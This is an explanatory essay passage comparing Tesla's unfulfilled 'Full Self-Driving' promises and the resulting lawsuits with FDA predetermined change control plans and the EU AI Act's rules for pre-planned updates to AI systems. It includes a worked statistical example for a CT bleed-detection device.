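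On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had gone further than the order required. In January it dropped the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada, according to Liberal.gr's *«Μάχη» Tesla με Τμήμα Μηχανοκίνητων Οχημάτων της Καλιφόρνια για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση*. Tesla also sued the DMV that February to reverse the decision and regain the right to use both names.

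### Buyers in court

Because the DMV's remedy changed Tesla's advertising but gave earlier buyers no money, many of them have sued. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, allowed two groups of Californians who had bought the software to sue together over the hardware claim. She excluded buyers of Enhanced Autopilot, a cheaper package, because its main features did not require full self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025).

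The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated her order on 16 October 2026. Vadum (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification*. When a statement is on a product's label, a court can assume that every buyer had it in front of them. Tesla's hardware claim appeared on a web page that buyers could skip when ordering the software, so the court couldn't assume that they had all seen it. The court did not decide whether the claim was false or misleading. The case is still pending, and Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

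On 29 October 2026, a court in Seoul rejected refund claims by 88 Tesla owners, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul court dismisses lawsuit by Tesla owners seeking refunds for ‘Full Self-Driving’*. The court found that the "Full Self-Driving" option had not promised driving without human intervention, and that buyers knew further features depended on technical progress and official approval. Tesla had also delivered some functions, including a recent update that let Hardware 3 cars recognise traffic lights and drive in cities. Realtid's *Domstol* adds that the court found Tesla did not breach the contract by giving these owners a lesser version than Hardware 4 cars receive.

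The court's reasoning works well for a late feature but less well for one the car will never have, which is how Musk had described unsupervised driving on Hardware 3 six months earlier. The difference doesn't matter if the contract promised only supervised features, as the court held, but it matters a great deal to anyone who bought the car because of the hardware claim.

Ben Gawiser, a Tesla owner in Texas, got his money back after suing in a small-claims court over the driving software he had bought for $10,000 in 2021. Playtech.ro's *Proprietar de Tesla câștigă în instanță 9.300 de euro pentru promisiunile FSD* reports that Tesla failed to respond in time and eventually sent him a cheque for $10,800. Because he won by default, the judgment sets no precedent and is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

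A Dutch group with almost 7,000 verified participants is preparing a collective claim on behalf of Hardware 3 owners, whether or not they bought the software. Playtech.ro describes documents from the Dutch vehicle authority showing that Tesla sought approval of FSD only on Hardware 4. If the documents are complete, Tesla can't blame Dutch regulators for rejecting Hardware 3. Owners in Australia and China have also sued.

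### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A firm that sells medical devices in the United States generally needs the FDA's authorisation before the first sale, and again before it changes a device significantly. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain their models often. In December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on the *predetermined change control plan*, a way to avoid seeking a new authorisation for each such change. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) dates to 18 August 2025.

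The maker submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both. Once the FDA has authorised them, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's procedure. According to a summary on Mondaq, the 2024 guidance has a section on tracking versions and says makers should document each change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final guidance covers all AI software in devices, while the draft covered only machine learning.

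Suppose a device reads CT scans of the head and alerts a radiologist to possible bleeding. The FDA has authorised it for two types of scanner, A and B, and its maker wants to add a third, C, whose images differ slightly in contrast. The notice announcing the guidance, FDA (2024), summarises the three parts of a plan, and the table shows how they might look for this device.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | In the example |
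|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes and the reasons for them | Retrain the network on images from scanner C so that more hospitals can use the device |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Reserve scans for testing, detect at least 90 percent of bleeds on C, and lose no more than 2 percentage points on A or B |
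| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining may damage performance on A and B, so the maker tests those again |

The protocol has to be precise about statistics, because a small test can give a flattering result by luck. The maker might therefore have to show that the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval is above 90 percent. If the device detects a share $\hat{p}$ of the bleeds in $n$ test scans that contain one, the lower end is approximately

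$$\hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

If the retrained device finds 282 of 300 bleeds, its detection rate is 94 percent and the lower end is 91.3 percent, so it passes. If it finds 94 of 100, the rate is the same but the lower end is 89.3 percent, so it fails. The protocol would need a similar limit on false alarms, because a device that flagged every scan would detect every bleed.

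If detection on scanner A fell from 95 to 91 percent, the update would break the 2-point limit and the maker could not release it under the plan, even if it passed on scanner C. The maker could retrain and try again, but each attempt gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. Suppose that chance is 5 percent. If the maker tests ten inadequate versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Requiring fresh test scans for each attempt would not remove this problem, so the plan should also limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

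If the update passes, the maker can release it and add scanner C to the instructions without asking the FDA again. The maker can't use the same plan to extend the device to detecting tumours, or to let it send patients home without a radiologist. Those changes would give the device a new purpose, and the FDA would have to judge them separately.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system is not a "substantial modification", and needs no new assessment, if the provider determined it at the time of the first conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements after the change.

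The European maker of the CT device could plan the update for scanner C similarly, but the Act doesn't require the FDA's three parts or always require an outside reviewer. An independent certification body assesses medical devices in this category, while the provider of a recruitment system normally does its own assessment. Such a provider could plan a change, approve its own plan and rely on that approval. A national authority can still inspect the system later, but by then people may already have lost jobs because of the change.

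### A plan as a product and a plan as a permission

If the CT device's maker never gets the update to work, hospitals with scanners A and B still have the device the FDA authorised. Nobody should have bought it for scanner C, because the instructions don't list C until the update passes. When Tesla's plan failed on Hardware 3, buyers didn't get a capability that many had paid for in advance.

The FDA's approach also limits which changes a maker can include in its plan. Moving from supervised to unsupervised driving resembles removing the radiologist, because a person no longer catches the machine's mistakes. That change would not have fitted into such a plan, even if Tesla had written a protocol for it. A narrower change, such as adapting the supervised software to a new camera, would fit much better.

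A Tesla buyer who has paid for a future feature may be better off in one respect than a hospital that expects to buy scanner C, because the buyer can at least argue in court that the seller owes the feature. An authorised plan allows the maker to change the scanner but doesn't oblige it to, so the hospital has no claim if the maker decides not to. A hospital that depends on the update should write a delivery date, and a refund if the maker misses it, into its purchase contract.

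### Approving versions nobody has seen

The obvious objection to such plans is that the FDA authorises software that doesn't exist yet, and so seems to repeat the mistake Tesla's customers made in 2016. Nobody at the agency has tested the version for scanner C, and its parameters may differ from the old ones in ways nobody can interpret.

Defenders of the plans can reply that Tesla's buyers had no agreed test, whereas the FDA approves a test and a set of limits that each new version has to meet before patients encounter it. The FDA wouldn't learn much from the parameters, and it would also rely largely on the maker's test results with an ordinary application. With a plan, the maker has to choose the test before it knows the result, so it can't pick one because its new version passes.

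This is a good reply for a change as narrow as a new scanner, where the maker can say in advance what might go wrong. It is weaker for faults nobody anticipated. If the retrained network started to miss bleeds in patients with metal implants, and the test set contained few such patients, the update would pass. An FDA reviewer who saw the results might have asked about implants, but could also have missed the problem. The maker also runs the test and profits if the device passes, so the agency has to be able to inspect the records afterwards.

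Several small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose a plan allows five updates, each of which may lower detection on scanner A by up to 2 percentage points from the previous version. Detection could fall from 95 to 85 percent without breaking a limit. If the plan instead measures the 2-point limit from the version the FDA originally authorised, detection can't fall below 93 percent.
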